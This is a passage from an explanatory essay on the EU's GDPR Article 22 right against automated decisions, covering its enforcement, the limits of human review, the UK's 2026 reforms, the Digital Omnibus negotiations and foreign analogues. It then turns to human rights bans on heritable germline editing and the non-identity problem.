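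Lack of resources explains part of the delay. *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, by the law firm E+H, reports that the Austrian authority had 58 staff at the end of 2025 and expected its budget to shrink from €6.1 million to €5.9 million. E+H also observes that well-argued complaints are becoming easier to file, which helps complainants but adds to the caseload. In Berlin, submissions rose by 52% in 2025 to more than 9,200, while the authority issued just under €80,000 in fines, according to MLex's *Berlin data regulator issued €80,000 in fines in 2025* (2026). But money is not the whole explanation, since the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, according to noyb.

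All these figures cover the GDPR as a whole, which also governs security cameras, data leaks and advertising emails. The EDPB breaks fines down by country, not by article, so its report doesn't give the share for Article 22, but that share is certainly small. The Hamburg fine equals about 0.04% of the 2025 total, and most of the Irish total comes from a single €530 million fine for transfers of personal data to China. By May 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum had collected at least 39 decisions by courts and authorities on automated decision-making, several of which rested on articles other than Article 22.

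### Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software proposes. At 20 seconds a file, one person could approve all 6,000 of the energy supplier's monthly applications in about 33 hours, compared with the 3,000 hours the authority estimated for real checks.

A token human review does not satisfy the law, as a court ruled in a case against Uber. The Future of Privacy Forum draws the same conclusion from a Portuguese decision on software that monitored students during exams, and from court cases about Dutch applicants for gun licences and Austrian jobseekers. Reviewers may also need training on when to overrule the software. However, an outsider can rarely tell whether a review is genuine, and the Uber drivers had to appeal to establish that theirs was not.

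Even a reviewer who takes the job seriously may not help much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the research available then that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make faulty software look acceptable.

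More recent experiments largely support him. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This is stronger evidence than experiments with online participants, who may have little at stake and no training.

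Human review can still help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, but the combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI. A reviewer is therefore most likely to help by having information that the software lacks, such as why an applicant has moved house three times. Reviewers have to talk to the applicant to get such information, because looking at the score again will not reveal it.

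This suggests that the right to state one's case matters more than having an employee involved. It also fits the European Commission's original wish to let people take part in decisions about themselves.

### Damages and collective action

Someone who has been harmed can also sue for compensation. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage under the GDPR, but claimants must prove that they had these feelings and that the breach caused them. Ireland's Supreme Court has said that claimants who suffered only distress should expect "very, very modest" awards. A person who had to buy more expensive electricity could also claim the difference, but few people would hire a lawyer over a few hundred euros.

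Critics of individual rights object more broadly that a complaint deals with one person's case, while a faulty scoring system affects everyone it scores, and that a single file cannot reveal a pattern. The KSV1870 decision illustrates both problems, since it stopped the agency from scoring one man but did not examine how the agency's scores treat different groups.

noyb's work on CRIF, another Austrian credit agency, is the best available reply. It organised access requests by 2,440 people and pooled the answers, as noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) describes. They contained more than 40,000 queries by companies and over 28,000 scores, on a scale that runs from 250 to 700. Women scored 547 on average and men 522. People in Vienna averaged 523, compared with 530 outside the big cities, and scores rose by about 2.6 points for each year of age. CRIF had payment records for only about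 10% of people. A man in Vienna who learned that his own score was 520 could not have discovered any of this.

The participants volunteered, so they may not represent Austria as a whole, and differences between averages do not show what caused them. noyb's account is also inconsistent. It says age appears to influence the score most, but quotes Schrems as saying that the score depends mainly on address data and that age has only a minor influence. CRIF's Austrian chief executive, Eisner-Schwarz, told customers that the score is highly effective at limiting defaults and rests on traceable scientific principles. She added that other credit agencies' consumer scores have the same analytical basis, which, if true, makes noyb's findings relevant well beyond CRIF.

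Pooled requests produce evidence, but people still need a court to get a remedy. An EU directive requires member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers. Austria enacted it in July 2024, almost two years late, according to the APPLIED project's *Country Report* (2024), and people must opt in to such actions. *Litigation 2026* (Knoetzl, Hanschitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that these cases are only slowly reaching the Austrian courts.

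noyb filed for an injunction against CRIF in June 2026 and opened registration for a separate action for damages. It hopes for about €500 per person, and participants pay a fee of €39 only if they win, as noyb explains. If 100,000 people joined and won, CRIF would owe €50 million, which is more than the Spanish authority's fines for the whole of 2025. CRIF argues that its scores are not decisive for companies' decisions and therefore do not require consent. Since *SCHUFA*, this has become the natural defence for a credit agency, and it obliges claimants to show how CRIF's customers use the scores.

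Individual cases have also had wider effects than the objection suggests. *Dun & Bradstreet* began with one refused phone contract, but after the ruling the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for Austria's credit agencies to inform it of the decision. The greatest success against CRIF so far came from ordinary lawsuits that the Viennese lawyer Robert Haupt brought independently of noyb. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court ruled in these cases that credit agencies may not collect data from address publishers that hold it for marketing. According to noyb, CRIF has no financial information on roughly 90% of people and bases their scores on address, age and gender, so the ruling could affect most of the register.

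The Supreme Court based this on the GDPR's rule against reusing data for a new purpose and, by noyb's account, did not rely on Article 22. A rule about where data comes from is easier to enforce, because claimants do not have to prove how a bank or phone company reached its decision. Even so, enforcement took years. noyb had complained about the same trade in addresses in March 2021 and won before both the authority and the Federal Administrative Court, but says that the companies refused to comply. It now expects several courts to consider whether the damages action is admissible before any judge considers whether CRIF owes people money.

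## Has the right against automated decisions lasted?

In the EU, the wording of Article 22 has not changed since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced the article with rules that generally allow automated decisions. The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025, and the member states have so far accepted about half of it. Several countries outside Europe have adopted versions of the right, most of them weaker.

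### Britain allows what it used to forbid

Britain's earliest version of the right, in the Data Protection Act 1998, was only a right to object. People could require an organisation not to make decisions about them by software alone, but they had to send it a written notice. The GDPR brought in the stronger European rule in 2018.

Three years later, in May 2021, a taskforce of Conservative members of parliament recommended deleting that rule, Article 22, and in September the government opened a consultation on doing so. Most respondents opposed deletion, so ministers decided to rewrite the article instead. Their bill to do so lapsed before the 2024 election. The Labour government that followed put similar provisions into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the change had support from both main parties.

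Most of the remaining data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the result as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

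Four new articles replace the old text, and none of them contains the old right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B still bans solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or the organisation has both a contractual or legal need and a substantial public interest.

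Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) explains that, for other data, an organisation may rely on any of the GDPR's usual legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. The one exception, under Article 22B, is a new British list of "recognised" interests that need no balancing against the individual's. In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

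Suppose Lena had applied for her car loan in Britain. The bank could refuse her through an automated decision because automation saves money, as long as her interests did not outweigh its own. She could demand an explanation and speak to a person, but she could no longer object to the automation itself. She might not notice much difference, since a bank in the EU can often do the same under the contract exception.

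The credit agency gains more. KSV1870 lost its case in Austria because none of Article 22's exceptions covered it. A British agency in the same position could argue that its legitimate interests are enough to justify the automated decision. British courts also do not have to follow *SCHUFA*, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, and it is stricter than the word "permission" suggests. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that human involvement must come before the decision takes effect, and the person involved must understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Occasional spot checks are not enough. People must also receive information about their own case, so a company cannot just repeat its privacy notice.

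The draft also gives "significant" a broad meaning. Its examples include dynamic pricing and recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. Because the same decision may affect a vulnerable person much more than others, organisations should apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify who is vulnerable.

The ICO's definition of a decision may be hard to apply. The new articles cover software that evaluates a person, but not software that only applies a rule chosen by a human, such as which payment cards to accept. The Austrian energy supplier's system did both. It evaluated people by scoring them, then applied a cut-off that a human presumably chose. The ICO would probably count that as a decision, since it gives eligibility for a rental property as an example of one.

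The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer, followed by a statutory code of practice. The change may also be smaller in practice for companies that operate in both Britain and the EU. Hogan Lovells suggests they could apply the stricter EU standard everywhere, which is simpler but gives up the new British freedoms.

### The Commission's proposal

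On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would state that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases already allowed, which are when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. But a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission presented this as a clarification that would give companies greater legal certainty.

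EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. That description fits the British law better, because the proposal allowed automated decisions "only" in three cases and so still forbade them in all others. The Commission's wording might have strengthened Article 22 in one respect, because it would have ended the argument that people must invoke the right before it protects them.

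People would also have kept their remedies, since the GDPR lets them complain about any breach involving their data. But the provision would not have named them as holders of a right, which could matter in court because judges tend to read exceptions to rights narrowly.

EDRi's objection to the contract test is stronger: it warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected to the package partly because it would make automated decisions easier. Under the Commission's text, a lender would probably have had to show only that it needed to assess credit before lending, not that software had to do the assessment.

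The Austrian authority had already come close to this result when it accepted that an energy supplier needed automation because the supplier received so many applications. A supplier with twenty applications a month could not use that argument today, but under the Commission's text it would not have needed to.

### What the member states kept

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to the Commission's proposal. Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026 and produced a series of drafts.

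| Text | Opening rule of Article 22 | Does it matter for the contract exception that a human could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | A right not to be subject to the decision | Article 22 does not say |
| Commission, November 2025 | Automation allowed only in three cases | No, under Article 22 itself |
| Council, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
| Council, April to June 2026 | A right not to be subject to the decision | No, under recital 38 |

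The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), struck out the Commission's changes to Article 22 and to the recital explaining them. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed this and urged governments to reject any attempt to reopen the issue.

The Council presidency reopened the issue two months later. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), reports that several governments had asked for a text preserving the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22. The presidency responded by restoring the right in the article and putting the looser contract test in recital 38.

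The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains the full wording. Article 22 again begins with the right, followed by the three exceptions and the existing safeguards. But recital 38 adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the company should choose the least intrusive one. It would therefore compare one piece of software with another, and would not have to consider giving the decision to an employee.

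A recital has less force than an article, because the CJEU uses recitals to interpret a law's text but not to override it. But the GDPR does not define "necessary", so a court would probably give this recital considerable weight. The governments thus kept the form of the right while giving companies most of what the Commission had offered them on contracts.

The presidency's fourth draft, in June, left both the article and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). Governments were due to agree on a position at the end of the month, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, as the Czech industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports.

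The member states agreed on their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, under the Irish presidency (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Germany had wanted, among other things, an assessment of the package's likely effects, which the Commission had not carried out. The last round of changes strengthened the protection of trade secrets and added a review of small companies' obligations (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The mandate therefore probably keeps the June compromise on Article 22.

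Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and negotiations cannot start until it does. Rudl expects this in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which presents noyb's scores, gives the Greens +17 and the Social Democrats +12. The scores reflect noyb's own view of privacy and cover the whole package, so they are weak evidence of how Parliament will vote on Article 22.

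### Losing the evidence for a claim

The Omnibus could also weaken Article 22 indirectly by restricting people's access to their data, which they usually need to prove that software made a decision. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. The Council's drafts replace this with a test of whether the person had an abusive intention.

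The Council of the EU's May draft includes requests meant to harm a court case among its examples of abuse. A credit agency facing pooled requests like noyb's might well call them abusive on this ground, but it would have to demonstrate the intention. In June the presidency asked governments whether they would accept a lower standard, where a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was abusive.

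Workers have particular reason to worry about this. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, Turki reports on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

The drafts did keep one protection. The Commission wanted to excuse some companies from telling people how their data is used if those people probably already know, but not companies that make automated decisions. The Council kept that limit. This would help someone like the Austrian energy customer, whose supplier's privacy notice had not mentioned automated decisions.

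### How the right changed as it spread

Brazil dropped human review from its version of the right before the law took effect. Its 2018 data protection act let people ask for a person to review decisions made by software alone. A presidential decree that December deleted the reference to a person. Congress restored the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many startups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but a company may have software carry it out.

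That seems a serious loss. A second program may catch a calculation error, but it is unlikely to collect an applicant's reasons for moving house three times unless somebody designed it to.

In 2023, South Korea amended its data protection law to let people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. The right took effect in March 2024. When someone refuses a decision, the organisation must normally withdraw it or have a person reconsider it. People cannot refuse a decision that rests on their consent, a law or a contract, though they can still ask for an explanation. These exceptions closely resemble the European ones, but the South Korean right applies only when a person invokes it.

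Article 24 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law also lets people refuse decisions made by software alone, and demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their interests. It forbids unreasonable differences in price between customers as well. The article lists no exceptions for contracts or consent, so the right to refuse is broader, as written, than the European one. However, China has no data protection authority independent of the government, so a refusal is hard to enforce against the state.

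California approved rules on automated decisions in September 2025 and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. People can opt out in advance, but a business generally doesn't have to offer this if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An earlier draft covered software that substantially helped a human decide, but the state's privacy agency narrowed the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

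South Korea, China and California have all adopted something closer to a right to object than to the ban that the CJEU found in Article 22. The idea that people should have some protection from purely automated decisions has spread beyond the EU, but without the rule that companies must not make such decisions in the first place.

### Why has the EU kept the right?

Constitutional rank is one possible explanation for why the right has lasted, but it gives Article 22 of the GDPR at best a partial immunity, Hohfeld's term for protection from legal change by others. Article 8 of the EU Charter, which ordinary legislation cannot override, protects personal data but does not mention automated decisions. It is unclear whether the Charter requires a ban like Article 22's, and the legislature can probably amend Article 22 as long as the remaining rules protect the Charter right.

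The British case fits this explanation. Britain excluded the Charter from its domestic law when it left the EU, and within five months of the end of the transition period the taskforce recommended deleting Article 22. But leaving the EU also made the law easier to change. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, whereas an EU law needs a Commission proposal, a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the European Parliament. It is unclear from the British case which difference mattered more. Brazil's experience doesn't settle the question either, because Brazil added data protection to its constitution only in 2022, after the veto.

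Fundamental-rights status did not stop the Commission from proposing its change, but it gave opponents an argument. The presidency called the GDPR "fundamental rights legislation" in its April and June notes, and in June it added that simplification should not substantively change the GDPR's core principles. The argument protected the wording of Article 22 better than it protected the contract test.

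The right also has organised defenders. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* attributes the Council's retreat in February to criticism from civil society, academics and data protection authorities. EDRi was one of those critics, so it has an interest in that account. The timing gives the account some support, since the presidency deleted the change to Article 22 ten days after the EU's data protection bodies delivered their joint opinion on 10 February 2026. That opinion may have mattered more than the campaigns, because the presidency named it as an influence on the next draft.

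Unlike loan applicants, these defenders can follow a long negotiation. noyb's *Ranking* (2026), for example, is based on an analysis of more than 1,000 amendments. But companies are organised too. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. More than 30 business associations signed a joint appeal on the package, and AAVIT counts June's postponement as a limited gain for them.

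In Britain, opponents persuaded the government not to delete Article 22 outright, but the government still abolished the general ban on automated decisions. Organised support for a right therefore seems to affect how much a government weakens it more than whether the government weakens it at all. People in both Britain and the EU kept the right to human intervention, which is easier to defend in public than a ban on efficient software.

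Weak enforcement may have protected the right from repeal. If Article 22 cost companies little, they had little reason to use money and political influence to get it repealed. This probably explains much of the lack of opposition under the 1995 directive, whose version of the right produced hardly any known cases. By the same reasoning, pressure should have increased once courts began to take the right seriously, and the Commission's proposal came just under two years after *SCHUFA*.

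The content of that proposal is harder to explain as a response to *SCHUFA*. The ruling created a problem mainly for credit agencies, which have no contract with the applicant, so a looser contract test does little for them. If the Commission had mainly wanted to undo the ruling, it could have redefined "decision" or given agencies their own exception. The proposal was also part of a large package to reduce regulatory costs, and most of that package had nothing to do with automated decisions.

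Germany reacted more directly. In February 2024, two months after *SCHUFA*, its government proposed a new legal basis for credit scoring that would have let agencies keep scoring people but barred them from using data such as addresses. The bill lapsed when the government fell. It would have made scoring fairer, so pressure on a right does not always come from people who want less protection.

British reform plans predate *SCHUFA* by more than two years, and Brazil dropped human review before anyone could enforce it, so neither government was reacting to a court ruling that had made the right expensive to comply with. Bolsonaro justified his veto by predicting costs to startups and lenders, and the British taskforce hoped that removing Article 22 would encourage innovation. Weak enforcement can therefore keep a right from attracting attention, but it does not protect the right once a government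 expects it to hold back an industry the government wants to promote.

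## Whose right does a ban on germline editing protect?

Article 22 protects people who are easy to identify, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software. European lawmakers have also treated heritable genome editing as a human rights issue, but it is much harder to say whose rights are at stake.

Most gene therapy changes cells in a patient's body, such as blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes. Editing the nuclear DNA of an early embryo affects every cell of the resulting person, including eggs or sperm, as Charo (2018) explains in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*. CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made such edits much easier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make the girls resistant to HIV.

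### The legal texts

European politicians had taken up the question 36 years earlier. The first text was *Genetic engineering* (1982), a recommendation to governments from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments. The Assembly argued that the rights to life and dignity imply a "right to inherit a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed". It wanted governments to add this right to the European Convention on Human Rights, but they never did. It also wanted an exception for gene therapy and asked for a list of serious diseases that doctors could treat with it. The right might therefore have allowed a doctor to edit a fatal disease out of an embryo. In *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity*, Scott and Wilkinson (2017) doubt that the Convention implies such a right and question whether it should include a right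 to inherit a disease.

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention (1997) is stricter. It allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. It forbids heritable editing even as a cure, but doctors may still give a patient chemotherapy that affects her eggs, because they are not aiming to alter her descendants' genomes. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) adds that states may not restrict this article for the reasons that justify limits elsewhere in the treaty, such as public health.

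The word "aim" in Article 13 is open to some argument. *Heritable human genome editing* (Scott, 2024) suggests that doctors who edit an embryo aim to change that embryo, and that changes in its descendants are only an effect. This reading fits the article's wording but not its official explanation, which allows only unwanted side effects and rules out modifying sperm or eggs for fertilisation. After re-examining the article in 2022, the Council of Europe also stated that nobody may use edited embryos for procreation.

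UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) is not binding. It describes the genome as the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", and mentions germline intervention only as a practice that could be contrary to human dignity. Article 3 of the EU Charter bans eugenic practices and reproductive cloning but does not mention germline editing. The official explanations of the Charter give sterilisation campaigns and compulsory ethnic marriage as examples of eugenics, so Scott doubts that the eugenics ban covers parents' private decisions. Coghlan (2022), in an article also titled *Heritable human genome editing*, thinks the ban arguably covers heritable editing, especially for enhancement.

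Ordinary EU legislation makes it hard to bring germline editing into clinics. The Dutch legal scholar van Beers (2020), in *Rewriting the human genome, rewriting human rights law*, points out that introducing it safely would require clinical trials, and the EU forbids gene therapy trials that change a subject's "germ line genetic identity". A 1998 directive also rules out patents on processes for changing that identity in humans, which removes a commercial incentive but does not prohibit their use.

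| Text | Rule on heritable editing | Whom the wording protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 recommendation | A right against it, with an exception for gene therapy | The person who inherits the genes |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Forbids it, even to prevent disease | Names no holder, but mentions "descendants" |
| UNESCO declaration, Article 24 | Possibly contrary to dignity | Humanity, under Article 1 |
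| EU Charter, Article 3 | Not mentioned | Everyone |
| Clinical Trials Regulation, Article 90 | Forbids gene therapy trials that cause it | The trial's "subject" |
| Biotechnology directive, Article 6 | No patents | Names no holder |

Who holds the right can affect what a rule forbids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, doubted that the EU ban on trials covers embryo editing, because an embryo may not count as a "subject". Van Beers argues that the subject is the person who will later develop from the embryo.

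### The future child

That person seems the most natural holder of the right, since she would have to live with any mistakes. But it is surprisingly difficult to show that editing harmed her. The difficulty comes from the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous:

1. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm. If a different pair had met, someone else would exist.
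2. Some decisions therefore affect who is born, as well as how well that person's life goes.
3. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. If someone has a life worth living, and would not have existed without the act, the act has not left them worse off.

In one of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child now instead of waiting, and so gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. We may well think she made a mistake, but we cannot easily name anyone she harmed.

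Scott reports that whether editing an existing embryo avoids this problem depends largely on how we describe the case. The edit alone changes a particular embryo that already exists, so it can make the person who develops from it better or worse off. (César Palacios-González notes that a very extensive edit could even produce a different person.) But if we consider the whole plan of creating an embryo in order to edit it, the child would usually not have existed without the plan.

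Suppose two people who both have cystic fibrosis want a child. All their embryos will have the disease, so they create one only because a clinic can correct it. The correction works, but the editing also damages a gene that the child's heart needs. The child cannot say she would have been healthier without the editing, because the couple would then have adopted instead. The same is true if the embryo was already in the clinic's freezer and the couple would never have used it unedited. According to Scott, Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder think this would usually happen with serious genetic conditions. They use the point to deny that editing benefits the child, but it counts equally against the claim that editing harms her.

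He Jiankui's twins are in a different position because their embryos were apparently healthy, so their parents might well have used them unedited. If so, the girls would have existed without the editing, and any damage it did harmed them in the ordinary sense. A child's complaint is therefore strongest against unnecessary editing and weakest against editing that prevents a serious disease, but Article 13 forbids both.

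Perhaps an act can violate a right without causing harm. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. In *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Austrian politician Schennach (2023) similarly objects that future generations cannot consent to changes in their genes. But nobody consents to the genes they get from ordinary conception either, and parents routinely consent to treatment on behalf of young children. The 1982 recommendation accepted parental consent even for experiments on embryos. And a child whom editing had spared a fatal disease would probably waive the right if she could.

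A better objection is that editing gives one person too much control over another. UNESCO's bioethics committee worried about people who might seem "designed on demand by someone else". When the Council of Europe banned human cloning, it made the related argument that everyone has an interest in keeping the composition of their genes essentially random. This concern about control is a good reason to stop parents from choosing a child's height or temperament. It is a much weaker reason to stop them from replacing a disease-causing sequence with a common healthy one, which Scott describes as correction rather than design.

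### Later descendants

Article 13 at least mentions descendants, but the non-identity problem affects them too. If the edited child would not have existed without the editing, neither would her grandchildren. Even if she would have existed anyway, a change in her health could affect when she has children and with whom, and so which grandchildren are born. After a few generations, it would be almost impossible to find anyone the edit had made worse off.

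Descendants also have interests on both sides. An edit's side effects might appear only after several generations, but an edit that removes a disease could spare descendants the disease too.

Even so, Schennach seems to care more about later generations than about the edited child. He would consider exempting "one-generation" editing, an idea still in development, in which the child would not pass the change on. If the child had an absolute right to an unaltered genome, one-generation editing would violate it as much as heritable editing would.

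### Humanity and its common heritage

If humanity holds the right, the non-identity problem does not arise, because humanity exists regardless of who is born. But it is unclear what humanity would own. The UNESCO declaration states that the human genome evolves and mutates, so humanity's heritage cannot be a fixed sequence. Replacing a disease-causing variant with a common one would add nothing new to the gene pool, whereas He Jiankui's editing added variants of the targeted gene that nobody had seen in humans before.

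Schennach warns that the side effects of heritable editing could end up "wiping out the human race as we know it". That is hard to reconcile with his view that extremely few couples have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. A harmful change in a few families would be terrible for them, but only very widespread use could endanger the species.

Humanity would also need someone to act on its behalf. International law describes the deep seabed as common heritage too, and has set up an authority to manage it for everyone, but there is no such authority for the genome.

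### Dignity and equality

Van Beers argues that the human-rights bans do not depend on anyone owning the genome. She distinguishes an individual side of human dignity, which protects each person's freedom, from a collective side, which limits what people may do with that freedom in order to protect the conditions that make everyone's freedom possible. Heritable editing threatens dignity because it could let one person design another. Van Beers complains that recent proposals to allow editing consider individuals and society but leave out humanity.

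Critics reply that human rights do not depend on having a particular genome. The Nuffield Council calls the opposite view "genomic essentialism". Van Beers agrees that this view would be a mistake, but says the bans exist mainly to prevent eugenics and new forms of discrimination. This answer is reasonable, though it largely gives up the idea of the genome as property and bases the case on equality.

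That case has a clear advantage, because it concerns people who will exist whether or not anyone edits embryos. UNESCO's committee feared discrimination against those who cannot afford genetic enhancement or do not want it, and expected social inequalities to become genetic ones. People with disabilities might also fear that others will come to see their lives as mistakes that someone should have corrected.

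However, these harms depend on how many people use editing and what they use it for. One couple sparing their child cystic fibrosis does not make anyone unequal, but decades of rich parents buying genetic advantages might. A ban based on this argument therefore depends on a forecast, much as risk-based regulation does. The law can also forbid discrimination more directly, as Article 11 of the Oviedo Convention already does for discrimination on genetic grounds. The objection about disability applies at least as strongly to testing embryos and discarding the affected ones, which many countries allow.

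*Does human genome editing reinforce or violate human dignity?* (Segers and Mertes, 2020) concludes that dignity concerns do not justify a complete ban on safe heritable editing, but should limit how people use it.

### Should the ban remain if editing becomes safe?

Many scientific bodies want to replace prohibition with regulation. Van Beers describes a plan in which governments would allow the research needed to make editing safe, then permit editing for serious genetic diseases but not for enhancement, while the public debates the conditions. Supporters point to embryo testing, which many countries limit to serious conditions without much difficulty. They also doubt that bans work. Charo argues that a moratorium does little to stop rogue scientists and does not help careful ones, and others expect patients to travel to countries with looser rules.

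Van Beers first objects that nobody can draw a clear line between treatment and enhancement. He Jiankui could say that he was preventing AIDS, but he edited healthy embryos. Researchers have also linked blocking the gene he targeted to better recovery from brain injury, so he may have accidentally enhanced the twins' cognition. The edit may also have made them more vulnerable to influenza and West Nile virus. The Nuffield Council found the line so unclear that it proposed asking instead whether an edit serves the future person's welfare and whether it would increase social inequality. Van Beers takes this as a sign that limits will loosen once the ban is gone.

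Regulators could use a narrower test, however. Scott cites an international scientific commission that in 2020 proposed limiting edits to those that change disease-related variants to sequences that are common in the population and known to be harmless. He Jiankui's edits would have failed that test, and so would any attempt to give a child new abilities. Governments might later relax the test, but they can also repeal a ban.

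Van Beers also objects that scientists have taken over the decision. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said that clinical use would be irresponsible without "broad societal consensus". Three years later, the organisers of the next summit called for a pathway towards clinical trials and barely mentioned consensus. The complaint is fair, but it supports a public decision more than a permanent ban, since a parliament could debate editing at length and then legalise it.

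Her most practical argument is that almost all couples at risk can already avoid passing on a disease by testing their embryos, so the ban makes very little difference to most people. For the few who cannot use testing, such as the couple with cystic fibrosis, the ban could mean not having a genetically related child. Whether they have a right to one is a separate dispute.

*Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2023) calls for a total ban on starting a pregnancy with embryos, eggs or sperm whose nuclear DNA has been intentionally edited. The Assembly wants the ban to remain "even if and when the technology is considered safe and effective enough". It also urges more states to ratify the Oviedo Convention, which 30 had already ratified. In 1982 the Assembly had wanted to leave room for therapy, so its position became stricter as the technique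 came closer to use.

The Assembly defended the ban by calling the risks serious and ethically unjustifiable. If editing becomes safe, medical risk can no longer be a reason to keep the ban. That would leave the arguments in Schennach's report about consent, common heritage, enhancement and equality, most of which are stronger against enhancement than against preventing a serious disease.

### A ban with no claimant

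Nobody can waive a right that no particular person holds. Parents and doctors who agree on an edit cannot lift Article 13, whereas a loan applicant can lift Article 22's protection by giving explicit consent. The authorities also need not wait for a victim or prove that the edit left anyone worse off, so the non-identity problem does not prevent prosecution. The Council of Europe expects states to have court procedures that can quickly prevent or stop a breach, and gives the example of a public prosecutor acting for people who cannot defend themselves.

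The disadvantage is that enforcement depends almost entirely on the state. The parents and doctors involved in an edit want it to happen and have good reason to keep quiet about it. Individuals cannot take a breach of the treaty to the European Court of Human Rights, although the court can consider the same facts if they also violate the European Convention on Human Rights. A child with health problems caused by editing could seek compensation under national law, but the clinic might argue that she would not exist without the edit.

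Courts also get fewer chances to settle what the ban means. OQ's complaint led the CJEU to decide whether a credit score was a "decision". But the British government, while still bound by EU law, concluded that the ban on germline trials did not cover replacing the mitochondria in an egg or embryo. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. One legal scholar whom van Beers quotes thought the CJEU might disagree, but the court could rule on the question only if somebody brought a case.

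## Has the ban on germline editing held?

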